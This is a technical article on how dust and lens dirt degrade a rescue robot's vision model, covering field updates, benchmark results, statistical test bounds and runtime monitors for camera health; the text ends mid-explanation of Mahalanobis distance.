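# Updating a robot's vision model in the field when its camera is degraded

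## Robot vision, dust on the lens and what updating a model means

Updating a robot's vision model in the field means changing the model during a mission, usually because the camera has started producing images unlike those the model was trained on. The problem arises mostly in places too dangerous for people. Robots worked at Chernobyl in 1986, at the World Trade Center in 2001 and at Fukushima in 2011, according to *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tracked rescue robot. *Saranga* (2026), a paper on palm-sized drones that navigate by ultrasound, reports that dust, smoke and fog are common in such work.

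### How a vision model reaches a robot

A vision model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build a person detector, engineers gather photographs in which someone has labelled every person with a box. A training program runs the photographs through the network, compares the network's boxes with the labelled ones and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers keep some of the labelled photographs out of training and use this held-out set only to measure performance, because the network's score on images it has already learned from would overstate its performance on new ones.

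The source model is the model as trained and tested before deployment. It is normally deployed as a frozen model, one whose weights do not change while it is in use. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) describes standard practice as treating models as static artefacts. Freezing keeps the model the engineers tested on the robot, but the test score holds only for images resembling the held-out set. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Research on updating models deals mostly with one type, covariate shift, in which the images x change but the right answer y for any given image does not, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition, with the example of a driving model trained in clear weather and then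 used in fog.

A detector attaches a confidence to each answer, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of its detections at 90% confidence are correct. Calibration can fail on unfamiliar images. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) warn in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that classification networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on such images, so low confidence is an unreliable warning sign.

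The detector's errors matter because other software acts on its output. In the delivery drone that Sinha and colleagues use as an example, perception feeds a module that predicts how nearby objects will move. The predictions go to a planner, which feeds the controllers that drive the propellers. Some newer robots merge these steps into one network that turns images directly into actions, a shift that Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues trace in *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026). Athena keeps the parts separate, with one computer for neural networks and another for navigation.

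Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, give an unusually exact account of how detections steer a robot. Their four-legged machine searches outdoor areas for hazardous objects and stores two totals for every cell of its map, H for the evidence of a hazard and M for the evidence against one. Both start at 1. A detection adds to H in proportion to its confidence. If the cell was in view and near enough for an object of the chosen size to be recognisable, but the detector reported nothing, the frame adds at most 0.9 to M. The ratio H/(H + M), which starts at one half, estimates the chance that the next look will yield a detection. After ten empty frames at close range from a stationary robot, M has reached 10 and the ratio is 1/11, or about 9%, so there is little reason to send the robot back.

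The weight of an empty frame decreases with distance and fast motion, but it doesn't account for a dirty lens. In a map like this one, a missed detection counts as evidence that nothing is there. If dust blocked the colour camera's view while the depth measurements stayed valid, ten frames without a detection would therefore clear a cell as thoroughly as ten clear views of an empty one.

### Dust in the air and dust on the lens

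Airborne dust scatters light much as haze does. *Dense Scattering Layer Removal* (2013) gives a simple formula for an image taken through a scattering medium:

I = t·L + (1 − t)·B, where t = e^(−ηd)

L is the light from a surface as the camera would record it in clean air, B is the light that the medium scatters towards the camera, and t is the share of L that gets through. t falls exponentially with the distance d, and faster in thicker dust (a larger η). If a cloud halves the contrast between a person and a wall when both are 3 metres away, it leaves a quarter of the contrast at 6 metres and a sixteenth at 12. Software can invert the formula to recover L, but dividing by t also multiplies the camera's noise, by sixteen at 12 metres.

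Dust clouds also move, so Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller photographed dust behind a tractor on Bavarian fields for *RB-Dust* (2023) only in winds below 5 km/h, when the dust would stay in view long enough. They also kept the camera lens clear with a compressed-air hose, because dust on the glass is a different problem from dust in the air.

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues worked out the optics of that problem in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (2009). Their formula is

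I(x, y) = I₀(x, y)·a(x, y) + c·b(x, y)

where I₀ is the clean image, a is the share of light that the dirt lets through at each pixel, b is the pattern of stray light that the dirt adds, and c is the total light falling on the lens. Distance does not appear. Both a and b depend on the camera and the dirt, not on the scene, so the smudge sits in the same part of every image until someone wipes it off. The dirt is far too close to be in focus and shows up as a soft blur. Wherever a is above zero, the edges of objects behind it survive faintly. Where a is zero, nothing of the scene reaches the sensor.

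Li and Cao (2025) make a similar distinction in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, after photographing scenes through glass smeared with mud and dirt. Software can sharpen a partly obscured region, but it can only fill a fully blocked one with something plausible. A robot looking for someone lying on the floor could miss them if the software fills that region with plausible floor. Changing the detector's weights does not recover the blocked view. Thick dust also falls outside the definition of covariate shift, because it changes what the same image patch is likely to show. A flat grey patch in a clean image is a wall or a floor, but behind a dirty lens the same patch may have a person in it.

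Some remedies take less effort than updating the model. Cars with outside cameras can carry cleaning systems that spray water or use ultrasound, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), and *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) proposes that a dirt detector should trigger the cleaning. *SoilingNet* (2019) recommends locating the dirt instead of switching everything off, because the clean part of the image may still be usable. A moving camera eventually brings hidden points into the clean part of the frame, and *Let's See Clearly* (2021) uses this to repair video with clean pixels from neighbouring frames.

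For updating, the main difference between a cloud and a smudge on the lens is how long each lasts. A smudge stays until someone wipes it off, which gives the model a stable condition to adapt to, whereas a cloud may pass before the update finishes and leave the robot with a model fitted to conditions that no longer exist.

### A robot in a collapsed building

In an imagined mission, a tracked robot built like Athena enters a collapsed building to look for survivors. It weighs 50 kg and measures 70 by 50 cm. It has a wide-angle camera, a depth camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, at each end. Its gripper has a thermal camera. An Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX, a small computer with 64 GB of memory, runs the neural networks. The robot has two 210 watt-hour battery packs and a Wi-Fi link to its operator.

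The robot's person detector was trained on clear photographs and uses images from the front camera. The lens is clean for the first 20 minutes. Then part of a ceiling collapses, and thick dust covers a third of the lens, blocking the same third of every image. The air soon clears, but the dust stays on the lens until a firefighter reaches the robot and wipes it off at minute 40.

### Three kinds of field update

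A field update is any change to a model's weights or internal statistics during a mission. The statistics are running averages that many networks use to rescale their own signals. The three kinds of field update differ in where the correct answer comes from.

Test-time adaptation updates a model using only the unlabelled data it is currently receiving. One common method uses pseudo-labels. The model makes a prediction, and the update program treats it as correct and adjusts the weights to make that prediction more likely next time. If the prediction was wrong, the update reinforces the error. Maharana and colleagues call the long-run result error accumulation. In the extreme case, called model collapse, the model gives the same answer or one of a few answers to every input. A collapsed person detector, for example, might never report a person.

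Speed is the attraction. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) reports 0.042 seconds per image for its own method and about one second for the slowest it compared. At top speed, Athena travels a metre and a half in one second, and as Sreeram and colleagues point out, a correct prediction is useless if it comes after the robot has committed to an action. No radio link is needed, but memory can be a limit. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that on a Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller board with about 7 GB of memory, methods that recompute weights by the usual training procedure could handle at most 16 images at once. Athena's board has more than eight times as much memory.

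Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adapt*, consider that training procedure impractical on robots. They build on a method that stores small sets of extra weights, trained beforehand on labelled images of various settings, and loads whichever sets best match the current view. They switch sets only after detecting a change of scene, which cuts the number of switches about a hundredfold. This takes little computation, but someone must have anticipated dust and trained weights for it before the mission.

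Test-time adaptation is an established technique for classification, where the model gives one label to a whole image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the technique as barely explored for detection, where the model must also locate each object.

The second kind of update learns from the robot's other sensors or from its own experience. When the thermal camera picks up a warm shape of human size, the robot uses it to label the same spot in the colour image. If the tracks slip on ground that the model had rated firm, the robot corrects that rating. These other sources can also be wrong. LiDAR works in the dark, but its view of a person is sparse and colourless, as *STARC* (2025) notes. Dust also scatters its beams, a problem that *ShotcreteDepth* (2026) describes for sprayed-concrete work in tunnels. A model trained on another system's output does not necessarily match that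 system's skill. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) trained an image network on the output of a mine robot's existing hole detector. The network excelled at detecting irregular holes but was poor at rejecting holes that did not exist.

This kind of update needs no radio, only enough computing power to train on board. How long it takes depends less on the computer than on how often the robot comes across people in the building whom both sensors can see. In a search for survivors, it may meet none between minute 20 and minute 40, and would then collect many examples of rubble but none of a person.

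The third kind is retraining on labels from a human operator, who looks at the robot's images and marks the people in them. These labels are the most trustworthy available but the slowest to get. Suppose the operator labels 60 images at ten seconds each. That takes ten minutes, half of the dusty stretch, before any training starts. At 10 megabits per second, sending 60 one-megabyte images out takes 48 seconds, and sending a 100-megabyte model back takes another 80. Training on the robot avoids sending the model back but occupies the robot's computer. Either way the radio link has to hold, and rubble can shorten its range. Athena's emergency stop, which sends far less data, reaches over 70 metres in the open and about 20 with obstacles in the way. The operator also sees through the same dirty lens, so cannot label a person in the blocked third. Sinha and colleagues place retraining between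 missions, when there is more time, though even then robots collect more data than anyone can store or label.

### Four questions

From minute 20 the detector reports fewer people, but this alone doesn't show that the lens is dirty, because a working detector would also report fewer people if the rooms were empty. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model's input and output during use and raises an alarm when either looks unreliable. The monitor has to distinguish images taken through a dirty lens from images of a dull wall.

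Instead of updating its model, the robot could switch to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour for when the main system cannot be trusted. It could stop and ask someone to wipe the lens, or turn to scan the room with the clean two thirds of the image. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity used a fallback on Mars. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) describes how it relied on inertial sensors instead of its camera during take-off and landing, when dust rose.

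The robot can carry the held-out set and test an updated model on it to check for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Because those images are clean, the test cannot show whether the model now finds more people through dust. That would require labelled images taken in this building through this lens, and none exist at minute 20.

When the lens is clean again at minute 40, the images look like the ones the source model learned from, but the robot is still running weights updated on 20 minutes of dusty images. A rollback, which restores an earlier saved version of the model, requires only the storage for a copy. However, something has to trigger the rollback, and it discards whatever the model learned about the building as well as what it learned about the dust.

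## How recognition fails under dust, and why tests before deployment miss it

From minute 20, the robot in the collapsed building runs its source model on images unlike any in its held-out set. Most of its detector's errors will be missed people. Dust can also make the robot report obstacles that aren't there, and a detector can give a wrong answer with high confidence. A test on clear images will reveal few of these errors.

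### People the detector does not find

The measurements closest to a dusty search come from drone photographs. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) used software to add dust, smoke, rain, glare and darkness, at three severity levels, to two sets of aerial search-and-rescue images, HERIDAL and SARD. It tested three detectors with different designs, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. Recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds, was between 0.75 and 0.89 on the clean images. Under the heaviest dust, which let through about a quarter of the light from the scene, recall fell to between 0.05 and 0.16.

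The remaining boxes were mostly still on the person, so an operator would see fewer boxes rather than misplaced ones. An empty frame is weaker evidence of an empty room when recall is low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a person is in view, and the detector never raises a false alarm. At YOLOv11's clean recall on SARD, 0.891, one empty frame lowers that chance to about 10%. At its recall under heavy dust, 0.058, an empty frame lowers it only to 49%. The hazard map described earlier would still give the two frames equal weight.

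Contrast alone does not predict how much recognition worsens. The heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust in AegisBench left almost identical contrast, yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.391 in the smoke and 0.058 in the dust. The simulated dust was brown, varied across the image differently from the smoke, and included coarse grains near the lens. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not isolate which of these mattered. Glare instead raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655.

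Real smoke also causes large losses in accuracy. For *Fire360*, Tiwari, Masoud and colleagues (2025) collected 228 videos from firefighter training and used Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, to locate gear such as helmets and hoses. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. Mean IoU was 68.2% in clean scenes and 22.9% in low visibility, although the scenes differed, so smoke may not explain the whole gap. They also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on questions about the images. Its accuracy fell below 10% in the most degraded regions, while human experts stayed above 80% in all conditions. The images therefore still held most of the information needed, and a better model could in principle use it.

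The best-known figures for dirt on the lens concern segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) trained the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on clean driving images and tested it on the same kind of images with generated dirt. Its mean intersection over union across all classes (mIoU) fell from 56.6% to 34.8% on WoodScape, a set of wide-angle car-camera images, and from 38.1% to 26.6% on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes.

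Training on dirty images raised the WoodScape score under dirt to 48.2% but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5 points. Part of the gain comes from the network guessing what the dirt hides. The researchers added the dirt themselves, so they had correct labels for the pixels underneath and trained the network to fill them in. The guesses are often right because road usually continues behind a smudge. In a search, such guesses carry the risk noted earlier for software that fills in blocked regions.

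| Images | Model | Degradation | Measure | Clean | Degraded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | YOLOv11 | synthetic dust | recall | 0.891 | 0.058 | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| SARD | Faster R-CNN | synthetic dust | recall | 0.879 | 0.160 | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| HERIDAL | RT-DETR | synthetic dust | recall | 0.792 | 0.071 | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Fire360 | Grounding DINO | real low visibility | IoU | 68.2% | 22.9% | Tiwari and colleagues |
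| WoodScape | DeepLabV3+ | generated lens dirt | mIoU | 56.6% | 34.8% | Uřičář and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+ | generated lens dirt | mIoU | 38.1% | 26.6% | Uřičář and colleagues |

### Dust mistaken for an obstacle

Dust hides objects from cameras, and it can also make laser scanners detect objects that aren't there. Peynot, Underwood and Scheding (2009), in *Towards Reliable Perception for Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Challenging Conditions*, parked an eight-wheeled vehicle in front of a fixed outdoor scene of boxes, poles and a tree branch. They recorded the scene in clear air, dust, smoke and artificial rain with four laser scanners, a radar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. In heavy dust the lasers often measured the distance to particles in mid-air and missed the objects behind them. Software that treats these readings as solid surfaces will place a large obstacle in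 the robot's path. Rain affected only about 0.2% of the laser readings, although some of those were wrong by as much as 3 metres. The radar's range readings barely changed in any of these conditions, but they were noisier than the lasers' even in clear air.

Peynot and colleagues computed the Shannon information of each image from the colour camera, which measures how widely the image's pixels spread over the possible grey levels. An image of one uniform grey scores zero. The score was steady in clear air and dropped when dust arrived. When a car drove past on a dirt road at speeds from about 10 to 90 km/h, the faster passes raised more dust and lowered the score further. Dust affected the thermal camera less, and smoke did not lower its score at all.

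This score is a forerunner of the health index that engineers now compute for cameras. It has a weakness on a moving robot because it depends on the scene as well as the air. The passing car raised the score because it was more detailed than the background, and a bare wall would lower it even if the lens were clean.

Comparing the laser with the radar gave a more specific sign of dust. If the distances they measured differed by more than about 1.1 metres, dust was a more likely explanation than noise. This rule removed all the dust from about 55,000 pairs of readings, along with part of a real wall that the two sensors viewed from slightly different positions. A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

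A false obstacle can stop a mission in an empty tunnel. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a vehicle whose planner treated dust as a wall. The dust stayed a constant distance ahead as the vehicle moved, so the planner kept routing around it and had only sideways paths left, although nothing blocked the way.

Robots underground also raise much of the dust themselves. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) notes that any movement in a mine stirs up settled dust. Teams had this problem in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots searched underground courses. According to *NeBula* (2021), at a practice event in a mine, dust largely obscured all the cameras within a few minutes of each run, and drones that navigated by camera lost track of their own motion. *System for multi-robotic exploration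 of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) reports that another team's drones raised so much dust on take-off that it hindered all the team's robots.

Engineers disagree about which laser echo to keep in dust. A single pulse can return several echoes, such as one from the dust and another from the wall behind it. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), discussing the artificial smoke in that competition, suggests keeping only the strongest echo. In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) found that the farthest echo worked better on a construction dump truck. Dense dust near the sensor gave the strongest echo and dominated the data, while the farthest echo preserved the ground and the objects beyond the cloud. The two findings are probably compatible, because thin smoke should reflect less than the wall behind it, and thick dust close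 to the sensor can reflect more. An engineer who had tested the strongest-echo setting only in thin smoke would have chosen the wrong setting for the truck.

### Wrong answers given with confidence

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) measured how a detector's confidence changes as other objects hide its target. In simulated scenes, the target, such as a soup can, stood behind a wall of other food items. With three items in front, the target was visible in every scene, and with twelve it was visible in 12% of them. The detector, Grounding DINO, had an average confidence of 0.40 in both cases. When the target was hidden, confidence still exceeded the threshold in 91% of scenes because the detector had found a similar item in front, and none of those confident boxes overlapped the target.

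Real video gave a similar result. In frames where less than 30% of an object's usual area was visible, the detector returned a detection 99% of the time, and 94% of those missed the object. The confidence of OWLv2, another detector He tested, did fall, but only from 0.12 to 0.04, which makes it hard to set a reliable threshold.

These scenes contained clutter, not dust, and the detector was often right that the kind of object it named was present. In a rescue, a robot could confidently detect a firefighter while a survivor lies hidden behind rubble. If it takes a second look only when confidence is low, it would not look again.

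Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can give plausible but wrong answers with little information from the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench, a test with 19,200 driving frames and 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and no image. According to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the results show that the models depend considerably on language priors, or expectations learned from text, when the image is poor.

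The scoring can hide this. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that about 78.6% of the answers in one of the driving tests were "going straight". A model could therefore score well without seeing the road. A search test has the same flaw if most of its frames contain no people. If 95% of frames are empty, a collapsed detector that never reports a person is right 95% of the time, but its recall is zero.

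### Why test sets contain so little dust

Dirty-lens images are awkward to collect. Uřičář and colleagues applied a random pattern of dirt to a camera, had drivers take the car out, and repeated the process. They could not photograph the same moment through a clean lens, so they could not directly measure how much the dirt impaired recognition. Labelling was also slow and unreliable, because smudges have blurred edges.

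The first public dataset of soiled camera images, part of WoodScape, appeared only in 2019, alongside the paper *SoilingNet*. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, later found that the dataset had imprecise labels and data leakage, in which information from the test images reaches the training set. Leakage makes a model look better than it is because the model has in effect seen some of the test.

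Datasets from fires and mines cover parts of the problem. *SmokeBench* (Jin, 2025) provides matched smoky and clear surveillance images of fires in their first 15 minutes. *FIReStereo* (2024) has thermal images and LiDAR data for judging distance, some recorded in smoke. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) offers thermal images of miners to address the lack of comprehensive training data for mines. The rescue robot's engineers could not use any of these to measure how well its colour detector finds people through a dusty lens.

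Cleaning up a dataset can also remove the hardest cases. The mine dataset in *DIS-Mine* (2024) came from video shot in extremely low light, but it excludes frames in which poor lighting left no people, equipment or other target objects to label. Excluding them is reasonable for training, but a test on the remaining frames will overstate how well a model performs in the dark.

### Imitating dust with software

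Most tests therefore add the damage to clean images. AegisBench does this with the scattering formula given earlier for airborne dust, tinting the scattered light brown and varying how much light gets through in different parts of the image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader toolkit of 94 routines, 41 of them for cameras, with four levels of severity. The toolkit can apply a fault to a stretch of frames and record which frames it altered. The main advantage of adding damage to clean images is that the same scene exists with and without it and the original labels remain valid, but the simulated dust may not resemble real dust.

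*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared synthetic and real corruptions for segmentation. They tested many models on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions, and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the average synthetic score correlated with the real one at 0.759, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was higher for synthetic snow, at 0.867, but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, at 0.680.

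Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones on average. That is fair for choosing between models, but a correlation doesn't measure how far scores will fall. If every model lost 10 points in synthetic fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation would still be perfect. ACDC also contains no dust, and the weak result for fog, the tested condition most like dust, suggests that synthetic dust may be a poor stand-in too.

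Uřičář and colleagues tested their generated lens dirt more directly, by training networks to find dirt and scoring them on 2,000 real dirty images. A network trained on 8,000 generated images scored 47.4%, compared with 74.0% for one trained on 8,000 real images. Training on both sets raised the score to 91.7%. The generated images were useful when added to real ones but were a poor substitute for them, even though people without expertise could not tell generated dirt from real dirt by eye.

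An improvement on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones. In AegisBench, the heaviest synthetic darkness reduced every detector's recall to zero. Further training on milder darkness raised YOLOv11's recall at the heaviest level to 0.188, but on 300 real night photographs the retrained model found only 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before. Those photographs showed city streets instead of rescue scenes, so darkness was not the only difficulty.

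### RoboSense 2025

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent public test of these problems, a competition with 143 teams and five tasks. In one task, vision-language models answered driving questions about images degraded by blur, occlusion or bad weather. The organisers' baseline model scored 43.5 out of 100, and the winner scored 61.0.

The winning model was much better at recognising that an image was degraded than at understanding what it showed. It answered every question about the corruption correctly but scored only 57.7 on open questions about objects. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene fell from 92.5% in the first phase to 53.1% on the hidden data of the second, where the baseline scored 78.6%.

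Other tasks changed the robot instead of the image. When the organisers moved the LiDAR sensors to new positions on a vehicle, the best team reached a detection score of 0.784, against 0.605 for the baseline. Another task tested detectors on drones and four-legged robots after they had been trained on labelled data from cars. This is a compound shift, because the sensor's height, motion and scanning pattern all change together. On the four-legged robot, the best entry scored 58.5 and the listed baseline scored 45.1.

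Teams could use unlabelled data and pseudo-labels to adapt their models to the new robots, but the baseline took about 24 hours to train on two data-centre processors. The rescue robot has 20 minutes and one small computer. The competition also tested corrupted camera images and new robot bodies in separate tasks, so it did not measure the combined effect of a dirty lens and an unfamiliar viewpoint.

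### What 3,000 frames without a miss can prove

Suppose the rescue robot's detector passes a test of 3,000 frames, each containing one person, without a single miss. If its true miss rate is p and the frames are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. A detector with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. After n independent trials with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

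Test frames often come from video, though, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Vinaykumar and Kamasani guarded against this in SARD by keeping related frames together when they split the images into training and test sets. If the 3,000 frames come from 30 clips of nearly identical frames, the test amounts to 30 independent trials. The bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is nearly a hundred times weaker.

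Most real tests fall between these cases. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between misses within a clip. With 100 frames per clip, a correlation of only 0.1 leaves about 275 effective frames and a bound of about 1.1%. Engineers can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, so they have to assume a value.

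Neither bound applies to dust that was absent from the test. A detector that finds everyone in clear air but misses 94% of people in heavy dust, as YOLOv11 did on SARD, would pass all 3,000 clear frames. If people appeared equally often in clear air and heavy dust during a mission, it would miss 47% of those appearances. Testing it on 30,000 clear frames would tighten the clear-air bound to 0.01%, but the miss rate in dust would still be unknown. This gap in testing also matters on roads, where US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

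### Listing the conditions to test

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose choosing test conditions systematically. They start from a list of factors that degrade a car's camera, sorted into five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, usage, environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Experts give each factor a few possible states. Lens scratches, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. Situation coverage means listing the possible combinations of these states and checking that the requirements address each one.

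The usage group includes contaminants, obstructions and scratches. Its six factors give 144 combinations, or 108 once contradictory ones are removed. Each remaining combination becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement, such as identifying pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. This makes gaps easier to find, because engineers can include a heavily obstructed lens without foreseeing the cause, such as a ceiling collapse.

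Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote a position paper, with illustrative expert judgements and no experiments. Their five groups of factors produce 252 rows, and engineers would need 756,000 independent frames without a miss to bound the miss rate at 0.1% in every row. The example grids also combine factors only within a group, but an obstructed lens in a dark room involves both usage and environment. Combining every row across the groups would give about 80 million situations. The paper leaves the question of which situations matter most for future work.

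## Experiments on detecting a degraded camera and choosing a response

No list of test conditions will include every kind of dust, so the robot also needs a runtime monitor to check its images during the mission. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor can only find the detector's errors indirectly, because a robot in use has no correct answers to compare its output with. The monitor can look for dirt in the image, measure how unusual the image is, test whether a stream of images has changed, or compare the camera with another sensor. Each method misses some faults, and the robot must still choose a response after an alarm.

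### Networks trained to find dirt

The most direct monitor is a second neural network that detects dirt on the lens. Annotators mark the dirty areas in photographs taken through soiled lenses, and engineers train the network to reproduce those marks. On the robot, it runs alongside the person detector and maps the dirt in each frame.

Beránek and colleagues sort every pixel into one of four classes. Clear pixels have nothing in front of them. Transparent dirt, such as a small deposit of dust, may blur objects but leaves their lines intact. Semi-transparent dirt, such as a thicker layer of dust, distorts shapes but leaves them recognisable. Opaque dirt hides everything behind it. In their first comparison of networks, the best one classified 94.0% of test pixels correctly, against 87.4% for the older TiledSoilingNet. The two scores are not directly comparable, because TiledSoilingNet used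 a much larger, mostly unpublished set of images. They also found plain labelling errors in 685 images, and about 1,375 images where annotators had applied the classes inconsistently. They cleaned the training data but kept the original test set, so some of the network's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

Nvidia's ClearSightNet detects camera blindness and sorts the affected parts of an image into two classes, according to Bajpayee in *DRIVE Labs*, the company's series of engineering posts. One class is for regions where dust, mud, snow or direct sun leaves no visibility, and the other is for regions where rain, water drops, glare or fog reduces it. The network also outputs the percentage of the image in each class. It takes about a millisecond per frame on Nvidia's Xavier computer, which is fast enough to check every image.

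These classes measure how much of the view is lost, but they group together causes that need different remedies. Turning away from the sun restores a saturated region but does not clear dust from the lens. Water drops on the lens and fog in the air both count as reduced visibility. A trained dirt detector can also miss dirt that differs from its training examples, so one trained on muddy car cameras may miss pale plaster dust from a ceiling.

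### A single health index for the camera

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) describes a monitor for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), such as lane keeping, that combines many kinds of degradation into one number. The monitor takes a single colour image and estimates the severity, from 0 to 1, of twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, defocus blur, glare, dark corners, sensor noise, wrong exposure, compression damage and lens occlusion. Dust is not included, and the closest kind is lens occlusion, which Aher simulated with soft, refracting blobs that are more like water drops.

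The health index H multiplies twelve terms together:

H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Here s is the severity of each degradation and k is its weight. Lens occlusion has the largest weight, 1.84, and compression the smallest, 0.76. Aher calls a camera healthy if H is at least 0.9, degraded if it is at least 0.6 but below 0.9, and critical if it is below 0.6. Lens occlusion of severity 0.3 gives 0.7^1.84 ≈ 0.52, which is critical, while compression of the same severity gives 0.7^0.76 ≈ 0.76, which is degraded. Because the terms are multiplied, one serious fault can lower H sharply. A plain average of the twelve severities would be 0.025 in both cases, which would make the camera look almost perfect.

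No driving dataset labels real images with camera health, so Aher created labelled images by adding one or two kinds of damage at known severities to clean images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and calculating the correct H with the formula. The trained network's estimates of H had a mean error of 0.064, which is small compared with the width of the degraded band. However, this error only measures how well the network reproduces the formula, and the formula's weights are Aher's judgements about which faults are most dangerous.

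A second experiment tested the index against an actual detector, YOLOv8. Aher raised the severity of each degradation in steps of 0.1 and counted H falling below 0.8 as a warning. Detector failure was a 20% relative drop in mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The detector failed under seven of the twelve degradations, and the warning came a mean of 0.47 ± 0.25 severity units before the failure.

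| Degradation | Lead (severity units) | Correlation of H with detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Snow | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lens occlusion | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Low light | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The lead is measured in units of severity, so the warning time depends on how fast severity rises. If dirt built up on the camera and raised severity evenly from 0 to 1 over ten minutes, a lead of 0.5 would give five minutes' warning. When a ceiling collapses, severity can jump from one frame to the next, and the warning then comes at the same time as the failure.

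A long lead can also mean that the monitor warns too readily. By Aher's formula, compression must reach a severity of about 0.25 before H falls below 0.8. Since severity stops at 1, a perfectly accurate index could give a lead of at most 0.75. The reported lead of 0.90 means the network warned while the true index was still above 0.9, in the healthy range. The index also triggered warnings for all twelve degradations, including the five under which the detector never failed. Aher does not give a false-alarm rate for clean images, which would show how much of the lead comes from warning too readily.

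The monitor transferred fairly well to real weather, identifying the conditions in photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% without further training. It also maps the unreliable parts of each image and rates every detection by averaging the map inside the detection's box. People the detector misses have no box and therefore get no rating, which is a serious gap for search and rescue.

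### Scores of how unusual an image is

Other monitors need no examples of dirt. They compare new images with normal ones and raise an alarm when the difference is large. The simplest raises an alarm when the model's own confidence drops, but confidence can stay high on unusual images. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks assigned about 4,000 of the pictures a probability of at least 0.95 of being a particular digit.

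A better score uses the values inside the network. Engineers run the training images through the model and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer. They calculate each neuron's average and how the neurons vary together, then measure how far a new image's values lie from that pattern. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

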